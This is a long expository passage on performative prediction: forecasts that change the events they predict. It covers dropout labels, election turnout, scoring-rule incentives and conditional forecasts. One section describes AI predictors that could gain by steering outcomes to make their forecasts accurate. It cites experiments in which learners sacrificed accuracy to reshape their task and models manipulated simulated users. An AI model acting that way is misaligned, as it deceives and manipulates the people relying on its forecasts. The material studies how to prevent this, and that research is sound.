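Random noise in the forecasts is the most reliable of these features. Some organisations add noise to protect privacy, so two students with the same attendance may receive forecasts of 58% and 63%. An analyst can then learn g(x, p) from the data for every forecast that such a student could have received. In simulations with 200,000 records, a small amount of noise was enough.

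A model that issues only a few labels can also help, because the label jumps at a cut-off while the features change smoothly. The Wisconsin comparison relies on this jump. To extend the result to students far from the cut-off, the analyst has to assume that the label changes everyone's outcome by the same amount.

The remaining way to isolate a forecast's effect relies on a forecasting rule that is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this overparameterisation. Suppose a student's chance of graduating is 0.3x + 0.5p, where x is attendance on a scale from 0 to 1 and p is the forecast. If p = x, the chance is 0.8x, and the analyst can't tell how much of this is due to the forecast. If p = x², the chance is 0.3x + 0.5x², and an analyst who knows that the direct effect of attendance is linear can attribute the 0.5x² term to the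 forecast.

The conclusion then depends on that knowledge. If the direct effect of attendance were 0.3x + 0.5x² and the forecasts had no effect, the data would be the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect the two relations to differ in shape. But developers usually make a model more complex because a simpler one seems to fit the outcomes poorly, so a curve in the forecasts is often a sign that the direct effect is curved too.

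When one of these conditions holds, the analyst can train an ordinary model to predict outcomes from both the features and the recorded forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on US census data with simulated responses. Their model predicted outcomes under a new forecasting model about as well as one trained on data collected under the new forecasts. When none of the conditions held, including the forecasts made the predictions worse.

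Perdomo and colleagues tried the same approach in Wisconsin. The department retrained its model every year, so similar students in different years could get slightly different forecasts. Adding the forecasts to a model of graduation raised its AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863, which gives no sign of an effect. But the researchers warn that the yearly differences may not have been random enough for the test to work.

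### Election forecasts and turnout

A national election forecast is harder to study because everyone can see it, so there is no comparison group. Presidential elections are also rare. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), argue that there are too few even to judge how accurate the forecasts are. Using the same records to measure how forecasts affect who wins would be harder still.

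Researchers can run an experiment that randomises what each person sees. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. A 55% share of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. The race looked much less close to people who saw only the probability. Those shown only the 87% chance expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote on average, while those shown only the 55% share expected 56.5%.

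They then tested behaviour with a game that 1,171 people played for five rounds each. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that supposedly came from a poll of the players but was in fact random. A forecast probability 20 points from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points from even odds reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The expected vote share had no detectable effect, although it varied only between 40% and 60%.

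The effect was similar whether a player's team was ahead or behind. An experiment that compared only forecasts of 10% and 90% would therefore have found no difference in voting, even though both discouraged it. Researchers need to include forecasts near 50% to detect this effect.

Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. Suppose 52% of the electorate supports candidate A, 48% supports B, and 60% of each side would normally vote. If people behaved as they did in the game, a forecast that A has an 80% chance of winning would lower turnout by about 5 percentage points. If both sides respond equally, A still gets 52% of the votes cast. But if only A's supporters see the forecast, their turnout falls to 55% and A loses, with votes from 28.6% of the electorate to B's 28.8%. Westwood and colleagues argue that something like this was possible in 2016, because the websites that published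 probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences.

Results from a game with small stakes may not hold in an election, where voters may feel a duty to vote and also hear from campaigns and friends. Westwood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for field experiments. They did check whether the result depended on group size. Telling 238 new players that their group had between about 32 and 512 members made no difference, and a further version with 662 players in groups of 4 to 21 again found less voting after more extreme probabilities. These replications make the result more credible for the game, but they don't show that it holds in real elections. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, Westwood and colleagues accept that their work cannot establish whether forecasts decided the 2016 election.

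Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion but is less specific. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast does, though, so their effect is probably larger. In experiments that tested telling people a race was close, telephone calls had an effect but postcards did not.

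A forecasting error occasionally serves as an accidental experiment. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Republicans' odds on a betting market rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose briefly. Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasts still had influence. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them the same way.

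### The costs of randomising

To measure g(x, p) directly, someone has to issue forecasts they don't believe. The players in the voting game risked a few dollars, but a random "high risk" label could affect how a teacher treats a student for years. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk and objected that such labels deny children a chance. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender would have to set interest rates at random, which regulation makes impractical, and that random forecasts would also make a prediction service less valuable to its customers.

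Being open about the experiment makes it fairer but can invalidate it. Teachers who know that a coin toss produced the labels will ignore them, and the experiment will measure the response to a forecast that nobody trusts. Randomising disclosure avoids this problem because every forecast that teachers see is genuine. It is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the forecasts help or when there isn't enough support for everyone, and much harder when a withheld warning might have saved a patient's life.

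A smaller experiment would randomise labels only near a cut-off. Wisconsin's department had chosen its threshold partly to get a manageable number of students in each category, so students just below it did not differ in any important way from those just above. The department could have assigned the label by lottery to students within two points of the cut-off and left all other labels unchanged. The result would apply only to those students, but it would not depend on fitting lines to the data.

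Long delays are another obstacle. A forecast made in eighth grade takes almost five years to check, and by then the department has retrained its model several times and schools may respond differently to its forecasts. If the effect is small, detecting it requires more cases, which makes the wait even longer.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model if its effects may be subtle, experiments are too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect its influence. This standard would exclude many systems now in use, because an effect of one percentage point can take tens of thousands of cases to detect. A more practical rule would be to decide in advance what size of harmful effect is unacceptable, then introduce the model gradually in randomly chosen places until the data can rule out an effect of that size.

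## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy will report

Even if an organisation can't measure g, its forecaster may know it well. A newspaper's analyst, for example, might understand how depositors react to her forecasts. The newspaper could try to use this knowledge by paying her for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, but such a rule rewards honesty only if her report doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, the number she reports also changes how likely the event is, and some probabilities allow a better score than others.

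### Choosing the world as well as the number

The expected squared error of a forecast p, called its performative risk, is (p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)). The analyst can reduce the first term by being honest, and the second by pushing g(p), the probability of a run, towards 0 or 1.

| Forecast published | Banks with a run | Error from miscalibration | Error from uncertainty | Expected squared error |
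|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

An analyst paid for accuracy would therefore publish 100%, the performatively optimal forecast, even if they didn't want any bank to fail. An honest colleague who published 10% would keep most of the banks safe but earn less.

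The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since the analyst would receive an infinite penalty if a single bank survived a 100% forecast. Her best report is then about 97%, which leads to runs on about 94% of the banks. This forecast is more accurate, but it saves almost no banks.

Every strictly proper scoring rule creates a similar incentive. Let V(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event's true probability is q. A 2007 theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery implies that V is convex, which means that its curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. For squared error, V(q) = −q(1 − q), which is lowest at 50%. A convex curve is highest at one end of any range, so a forecaster who must be honest but can choose among several fixed points will always prefer the highest or the lowest. In the bank example,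 10% and 90% tie. If the lower fixed point were 20%, its expected squared error would be 0.16, and even an honest analyst would score better by publishing 90%.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can also lead to deaths that a higher forecast would have prevented. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, this chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't bring extra care, even though 90% of these patients then die. The expected squared error is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast above 70%.

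### How far the best report is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if g is drawn at random from a suitably broad family of smooth responses, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring forecast. They also showed that weak influence doesn't guarantee honesty. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, some response with a slope below 1 makes that forecast the only fixed point but not the best report.

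With two outcomes and squared error, a little calculus explains why. The slope of the expected error at p is 2(p − g(p)) + g′(p)(1 − 2p), where g′(p) is the slope of the response. At the best forecast between 0 and 1 this must be zero, so

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½).

The left side is the forecast's error, which is zero only if the response is flat at p or the forecast is exactly 50%. These exceptions are rare, but the main road from earlier sections is one of them because its fixed point is 50%.

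The formula also gives the direction of the error. If the response rises with the forecast, the forecaster reports a number further from 50% than the truth. If it falls, the forecaster hedges towards 50%. Suppose that on another road g(p) = 0.98 − 0.4p, so the correct warning is a 70% chance of a jam. The best-scoring warning is about 66%, which diverts fewer drivers and raises the chance of a jam to about 72%.

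If the steepest slope of g is L, the error is at most L × |p − ½|, which is at most L/2. When L is 0.1, for example, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most five percentage points. This is the two-outcome case of a bound that Oesterheld and colleagues proved for any number of outcomes. The table covers the case where g is a straight line with its fixed point at 70%.

| Slope of g | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Error in points |
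|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% | 6 |

The error first grows with the slope and then shrinks, because the forecast cannot go above 100% and the outcome follows it more and more closely. A small error therefore doesn't imply that the forecaster has little influence. For straight lines with a slope above ½, the best report is always 0% or 100%. (This is the threshold that Miller and colleagues found, beyond which performative risk may no longer be bowl-shaped.)

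Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them; they stopped the search for each of the others after two minutes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the error of a forecast that is seven percentage points too high for one outcome and seven too low for another. The median distance was 0.076, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.152 away from the fixed point.

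The size of the error depended somewhat more on the position of the fixed point than on the strength of the response. Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from giving all five outcomes equal chances. Since the responses were random and not based on how any real audience behaves, the averages are a poor guide to the error in a particular forecasting problem. But they suggest that this incentive normally produces errors of several points, not just in the bank example.

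### Scoring rules with very uneven stakes

The newspaper could look for a better scoring rule. Under any proper rule, the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q equals

V(p) + V′(p)(q − p),

which is the height at q of the line that touches the curve V at p. Repeating the calculation above with a general V gives an error of g′(p) × V′(p)/V″(p). The newspaper can't control g′, but it can choose a V for which V′/V″ is small everywhere. With V(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K, so the error is at most L/K. In the bank example, L is about 1.25, and K = 125 keeps the forecast within one point of the truth.

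Oesterheld and colleagues used exponential rules of this kind to prove that, for two outcomes, the error can be made arbitrarily small. But the rule still favours one fixed point over the others. With V(p) = e^(125p), honest scores rise with the probability of a run, so the analyst publishes about 91%, and about 91% of banks have a run. With V(p) = e^(−125p), honest scores fall as that probability rises, and she publishes a little under 10%. Whoever writes the rule therefore determines how many banks have a run, possibly without realising it.

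The stakes under such a rule are also very uneven. With K = 125, the same small error reduces the analyst's reward about 270,000 times as much near 60% as it does near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI model trained with this rule might predict poorly wherever the stakes were tiny. The researchers also proved that every rule with the same guarantee has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

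With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. V is a surface above the triangle of possible forecasts, and the expected score is the height, above the true probabilities, of a plane that touches the surface at the forecast. A sloping plane is level in one direction, and misreporting in that direction lowers the expected score by almost nothing. If it also moves the true probabilities toward where the plane is higher, the forecaster gains by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for every proper rule, some response within the permitted steepness has this effect. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least roughly proportional to L.

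### Treating the outcome as given

The analyst gains from misreporting because she takes into account the outcomes each forecast would produce when she compares forecasts. The stability test removes this gain by holding the outcomes fixed. Only fixed points pass the test under any strictly proper scoring rule.

Ordinary step-by-step training applies this test automatically. After the analyst publishes p and sees the outcome y, she moves her next forecast slightly in the direction that would have reduced (y − p)² with y held fixed. On average, this moves the forecast towards g(p), and it stops moving only where g(p) = p. In the bank example, she ends up near 10% or 90%, as the newspaper did with repeated updating. If she also accounted at each step for how p changes the chance of a run, she would end up at about 3% when starting below roughly 52%, and at 100% when starting above it.

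Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecaster as two parts playing a game. One part chooses the report to match the forecaster's current beliefs, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the report's effect on the outcome. If neither part can anticipate the other, the game settles only at fixed points, where the report matches the updated beliefs. If the reporting part moves first and foresees the update, it will choose the best-scoring forecast instead. An AI model could therefore predict the effects of its forecasts without using them to improve its score.

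Regret also holds the outcomes fixed. It compares the forecaster's error with that of a rival who knows what the forecaster has published and may change its own forecast every time. This is a stricter test than comparison with the best single model, which earlier guarantees used. A newspaper that publishes 100% has an expected squared error of 0.054, but a rival forecasting 94.6% for the same banks would have an error of 0.051, so the newspaper's regret is about 0.003 per bank. A newspaper that publishes 10% has a larger error, 0.090, but no regret, because no rival could do better on its banks.

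Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for continuous responses and under mild conditions on the scores, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average gap between p and g(p) does. The forecasts don't have to settle on one value. A newspaper that alternated between 10% and 90% would have no regret, even though it would alternately calm and alarm depositors.

Prediction markets can weaken the incentive by dividing the influence among many people. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse, each trader's forecast is scored with a proper scoring rule, and the market's forecast is the average of these forecasts, weighted by the traders' capital. A trader with a share w of the capital can move the market forecast only w times as far as a sole forecaster could, so the bound on their error shrinks by the same factor. With L = 1.25 and squared error, a trader with 1% of the capital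 errs by at most about 0.6 points. If all the traders are small, the market forecast must be close to a fixed point.

This result can fail if one trader is large. The small traders will still forecast the true probability, after allowing for the large trader's influence, but the published average may be wrong. The theorem also assumes that traders care only about their scores. Someone who had bet heavily on the bank's shares falling might accept a loss in the prediction market to start a run on the bank.

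Small traders don't remove the forecast's influence on events either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a public market price is most likely to fulfil itself when the people who watch it also largely determine the outcome, as participants in financial markets do. The price in an election market may defeat itself if it leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home or the other side to mobilise. Researchers don't know how much a price adds to the effect of other news, because they don't yet have the natural experiments or statistical methods needed to measure it.

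### Leaving no choice among honest forecasts

These methods find fixed points without selecting for the most predictable one, which removes an incentive to cause harm. The fixed point they reach depends instead on the starting forecast, the size of the training steps or the traders' initial expectations. A newspaper can therefore still end up forecasting 90%, where most of the banks fail.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes reporting a set of probabilities, calculated by a fixed rule that leaves the forecaster no choice. In its example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each become correct if announced. A forecaster that chose one of them would be deciding the company's future for reasons the founder never gave. The reported set is instead the smallest one that meets two conditions. Whatever part of the set people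 adopt and act on, the resulting probability must be in the set, and every probability in the set must be able to arise in this way.

The rule is simple when the response is rising and continuous, only intervals are allowed, and announcing an interval never produces a result outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. The forecaster starts from b, the probability without a forecast, and repeatedly updates the number to account for the effect of announcing it. When the number settles, the forecaster reports the interval between b and that final number. If the startup's chance without a forecast is 40% and updating lowers it to 10%, the forecaster reports 10% to 40%.

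The answer leaves out 80% and 90% because updating from 40% never reaches them. A more even-handed version includes every fixed point, but in the paper's example it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which tells the founder very little. The forecaster no longer has any discretion, but the designer still has to choose which version to use. A founder who must act on one number has to choose it herself.

### AI models that predict

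Some AI safety researchers hope to make very capable systems safer by having them only answer questions, without pursuing goals of their own. But an AI model could influence events through its answers if it chose them for their expected score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a model which maximised its long-term accuracy might gain by making the world more predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose its World Cup match and then deliberately plays badly.

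Developers can avoid rewarding a model for influencing outcomes by training it on past data, because its predictions can't change what has already happened. Hudson lists four ways in which a model could still come to favour forecasts that make themselves accurate.

1. The model may search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to do so.
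2. Something other than step-by-step training may select models for accuracy. Examples are economic competition and training methods that copy the best performers in a population.
3. A model trained only on past data may behave differently once its forecasts can affect outcomes.
4. Developers may build powerful models by methods that don't use gradual, gradient-based updates at all.

A model that reports what it believes and a model that reports whatever will score best give the same answers when forecasts have no effect, so past data cannot distinguish them. They differ only after deployment, when their forecasts can affect outcomes. Good performance on past data is therefore compatible with either habit, but this leaves open which one training is likely to produce.

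Selection has some experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained simple learners to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best prediction for both was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, so a learner could accept a worse score now to make its task easier later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

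The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, learners often made the prediction that lowered their immediate accuracy, although accuracy was measured the same way as before. Selection favoured learners that happened to have made their own task easier. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, and among less accurate recommenders the method caused less change than ordinary training.

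Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner changed its environment, another learner would usually get the benefit. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender. A precaution that works in a small test may therefore fail in a more complicated system.

Hudson's experiments show what can happen when training does follow a forecast's influence. The models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose among the actions using these predictions. Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the user's choice. The models became more accurate about the actions that users chose, but less accurate across all eight, and users gained less than they did from models without this incentive. Blocking that part of the signal, which resembles a return to training on past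 data, reduced the manipulation. This was a toy environment with the incentive built in, so it is evidence of the damage such training can do and not of how often the problem arises by itself. (Hudson's remedy, like that of Boeken and colleagues, involves scoring forecasts made separately for each possible action, which the next section covers.)

### Keeping the incentive out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the case for training on past data into design requirements. The paper calls training consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards or selects a model for the effects of deploying its predictions. The model learns from a fixed data set, and developers may compare saved versions only by their performance on those data. The model can still predict what would happen if someone published a particular forecast,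 because predicting a consequence doesn't require a reward for causing it.

If a published forecast has several fixed points, separate software chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If no fixed point exists, the software can pick the forecast closest to being one. Others could then see the choice that the bank analyst made for her own benefit. Someone still has to write good criteria, and the software needs accurate predictions of harm to apply them.

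Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model by accident. They think that causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which only a tiny fraction of possible models would make. They prove that the probability of obtaining such a model is at most this fraction multiplied by a factor for how much training favours dangerous models over others with the same training loss. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, and they support this with arguments rather than measurements. Their argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors. They acknowledge that a model could contain a hidden process with its own aims, although they expect this to be rare.

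Developers can easily break the requirement after training. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the incentive returns if developers search for training settings that give the best total score in live use, or use reinforcement learning methods that estimate how each forecast affects the expected score. Bengio and colleagues prohibit even choosing between saved versions of a model based on their error after deployment. They do allow developers to train a later model on outcomes observed after deployment. This is a form of repeated updating, which has no built-in preference for the most predictable fixed point.

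Keeping the model with the best live record would be enough to bring the problem back. Suppose a company runs two bank forecasters in similar cities, one that always publishes 10% and one that always publishes 100%. After a year, the first has an average squared error of about 0.09 and the second about 0.054, so the company replaces the first with the second. About 95% of the banks in both cities will now have a run, even though neither forecaster has learned to manipulate anyone.

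## Forecasts conditional on the action taken

A forecaster who publishes a single number has to predict both how people will react to it and what will happen afterward. A conditional forecast consists of a separate forecast for each action that someone might take in response, so the forecaster does not have to predict the reaction.

In the threshold epidemic, no single forecast is correct. Boeken and colleagues point out that the health agency can avoid this problem by publishing two forecasts, a 100% chance of an epidemic without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both are correct whatever the policy makers do. If the policy makers choose the action with the lower forecast, they impose distancing and no epidemic follows. This doesn't contradict the 100% forecast, which applied only without distancing.

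Climate scientists already forecast this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, publishes projections of global temperature for several emissions scenarios. An alarming projection may lead governments to cut emissions. The cuts would change which scenario occurs, but not how much the planet would warm under each one.

A conditional forecast would also have helped the two-group hospital. It would have shown doctors that high-risk patients had a 50% chance of survival with treatment and a 30% chance without it, and therefore how much treatment helped. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin recommend such forecasts whenever predictions help to decide who receives a public service or medical care. One of their examples is a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The risk was low only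 because hospitals had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to admit only high-risk patients would have sent them home.

Their other example is a dispute over who should get job training. Some officials want to reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training the highest-risk group wastes money. Others want to help the highest-risk group first. A forecast of who will stay unemployed can't settle this, because it doesn't show whom training would help. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk workers most. Giving those workers priority could satisfy both sides, because it would narrow the gap in long-term unemployment between men and women without raising the overall rate.

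### When the action carries all the influence

Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant if its probability under each action doesn't depend on the forecast. That probability is then the only correct forecast for that action, so the forecaster doesn't have to search for a fixed point or choose among several.

Their main theorem concerns an analyst who knows which factors can influence which, but not how strongly or in what way. The analyst can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the action blocks every route by which the forecast could be linked to the outcome, in which case the outcome is forecast-invariant. If any route stays open, some response that fits the analyst's knowledge has no correct forecast, even if the forecaster only has to be right about actions that people might take.

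Even when forecasts are conditional on the action, they can still influence the outcome in other ways. Suppose that people choose to stay at home whenever the forecast for "no distancing order" is above 50%, and that this also prevents the epidemic. Without an order, an epidemic then follows any forecast up to 50% and never follows a higher one, so no forecast for that action is correct. The agency could add the public's behaviour to its list of conditions, but this would make the list longer. Vague descriptions of actions cause the same problem. In an example from Hudson, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant, and the forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders there.

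Confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, can also make the correct conditional forecast depend on the forecast issued. Suppose that half of all outbreaks are severe, and that policy makers know which ones from confidential hospital reports. With distancing, 40% of severe outbreaks and no mild ones become epidemics. After an alarming forecast, the policy makers impose distancing in every outbreak, and 20% of these become epidemics. After a reassuring forecast, they impose it only in severe outbreaks, and 40% of these become epidemics. The correct probability of an epidemic with distancing therefore changes with the forecast, even though the forecast affects outcomes only through the decision to impose distancing.

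The theorem is strict because it covers every possible response, including those with jumps. If the remaining influence is continuous, Brouwer's theorem again guarantees a fixed point, though there may be several. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance can be hard to justify in practice. It is more plausible for a forecast that only a doctor sees, and uses only to choose a treatment, than for one that millions of people read. They also mention Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland who instead predicted only a short way ahead, so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result.

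### The forecast that nobody checks

Conditional forecasts create a new problem, because nobody observes the outcomes of rejected actions. Boeken and colleagues illustrate it with an example adapted from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. In it, a company chooses one of two projects. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 25%. The company picks the project with the higher forecast and pays its forecaster according to the Brier score, which is minus the squared error, so higher is better.

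| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project chosen | Chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.19 |

The forecaster gains by understating project A's chances because project B's result is easier to predict. The company never starts A, so it can't discover that the forecast for A was false, and the forecast for B is exactly right. An auditor who checked hundreds of such decisions would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated, even though the company had chosen the worse project every time.

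In Hudson's intensive-care example, extra care cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%, but doctors won't give it if the forecaster falsely claims that it would raise the risk above 90%. With this false claim, the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast that leads to extra care.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the Brier score to all symmetric scoring rules, which don't depend on which outcomes the decision maker wants. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule for a single forecaster guarantees that this action is really the best one.

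The forecast for the chosen action can also be wrong. Suppose the company picks B only if the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. Reporting 40% for both gets B chosen and earns an expected score of −0.21, which is better than the −0.25 expected from honest forecasts. Boeken and colleagues generalized this into an impossibility theorem for any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of a predictable event can score better than a correct forecast of an unpredictable one. For every such rule, some way of choosing actions rewards a false forecast for the chosen action, even if the outcome is forecast-invariant and every action has some chance of being chosen.

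Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each possible action and bets on rejected actions are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance.

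Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. If this trader is honest, the company chooses wind, whose forecast she has not improved, so she earns nothing. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she is paid for her correction.

### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

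One remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision maker's success. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every scoring rule that reliably produces good recommendations amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision maker's project.

Suppose the company offers its forecaster up to 100 shares, each paying $1 if the chosen project succeeds. The first share costs one cent, the next two cents, and so on. A forecaster who recommends A, with its 50% chance of success, will buy about 50 shares and expect a profit of about $12. A forecaster who recommends B will buy about 25 shares and expect a profit of about $3. The forecaster therefore recommends the better project, and the number of shares bought reveals its chance of success. If the company consults several experts, it must not let them bet against the project, since they could profit from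 its failure.

However, the company learns only the expected value of the recommended action. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no rule can also give the expert a strict reason to be honest about anything else, such as the spread of possible results, without sometimes encouraging a bad recommendation. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while another leads to a bad outcome for certain. Under a standard quadratic score, an honest expert would expect to score 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

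Boeken and colleagues get more information by assuming that the decision is never close. If the company knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount, it can add an accuracy bonus no larger than that amount. The bonus rewards a correct forecast for the chosen action but cannot make a worse action more profitable to recommend. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies to rules that have to work however close the decision is.

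Both methods require the decision maker to put a value on every outcome. This is easy for a company that cares only about profit but hard for a hospital comparing survival with disability. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or is able to report. For example, an AI model rewarded according to its users' reported satisfaction might earn the most reward by recommending actions that distort those reports.

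### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues keep the incentive for accuracy but require the decision maker to give every action some chance of being chosen. The decision maker then divides the forecast's score by the probability of the action taken. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students would neglect questions that were less likely to be marked, but the assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and counting the less likely ones for more.

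Suppose the company picks the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It multiplies the squared error by ten after an unlikely choice and by about 1.1 after a likely one. Both forecasts then count equally on average, whichever project the company favours. An honest forecaster has an expected total error of 0.44, compared with 0.53 for one who reports 20% for A.

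Without this weighting, choosing at random some of the time doesn't ensure that honest forecasts score best. Boeken and colleagues return to the company that picks B only if the forecasts fall on the right sides of 40%, and let it choose at random a third of the time. Reporting 40% for both projects still has an expected score of −0.22, which is better than the −0.24 for honest forecasts.

The drawback is that the company sometimes knowingly picks the worse project, which lowers its average chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. It could reduce the chance of a bad choice to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the error by 1,000 whenever it made that choice. Chen and colleagues proved that decision markets must randomise, and that randomising is almost always necessary with a single expert, because experts gain nothing from being accurate about an action that nobody will try.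 The method therefore can't be used where one of the actions is unacceptable, such as withholding an effective treatment from a hospital patient.

### Charging only for miscalibration

Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the forecaster only for miscalibration, not for the outcome's uncertainty, which is lower for project B. They call this penalty the performative divergence.

The decision maker has to estimate it from repeated cases. Suppose that the same forecast p leads to the same action in n cases, and the event happens in a fraction r of them. The charge is

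(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The observed fraction r will differ from the true probability by chance, and the second term corrects for this. If the forecast is 50% and the event happens in six of ten cases, the charge is 0.01 − 0.027, or about −0.017. Individual charges can be negative, but their average is exactly the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability.

A forecaster can now minimise the expected charge only by being right about the actions that the decision maker takes. In the two-project example, the honest forecaster has an expected charge of zero, but so does one who gets B chosen by reporting 20% for A. The forecaster no longer gains by lying, but still has no incentive to be honest about A. If every action has some chance of being taken, honesty about all of them becomes strictly best, and the decision maker doesn't need to know those chances.

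The formula requires at least two comparable cases for each action taken. A lender can easily meet this condition, but a government choosing a climate policy can't, since it will see only one outcome.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson instead proposes hiring two forecasters and paying each the difference between their own score and their rival's. If both are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever action the decision maker takes. Choosing an easier project raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it.

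Suppose the company uses the more favourable forecast for each project, and one forecaster is honest. The table shows what the other forecaster can expect.

| Report by the other forecaster | Project chosen | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0 |
| 20% for A | A | −0.09 |
| 60% for B | B | −0.12 |

Understating A's chances no longer works, because the company still chooses A if the other forecaster honestly reports 50%. If both forecasters reported 20% for A, the company would choose B and each would receive nothing. Either could then expect to earn 0.09 by reporting the true 50% instead, so they would not both keep reporting 20%.

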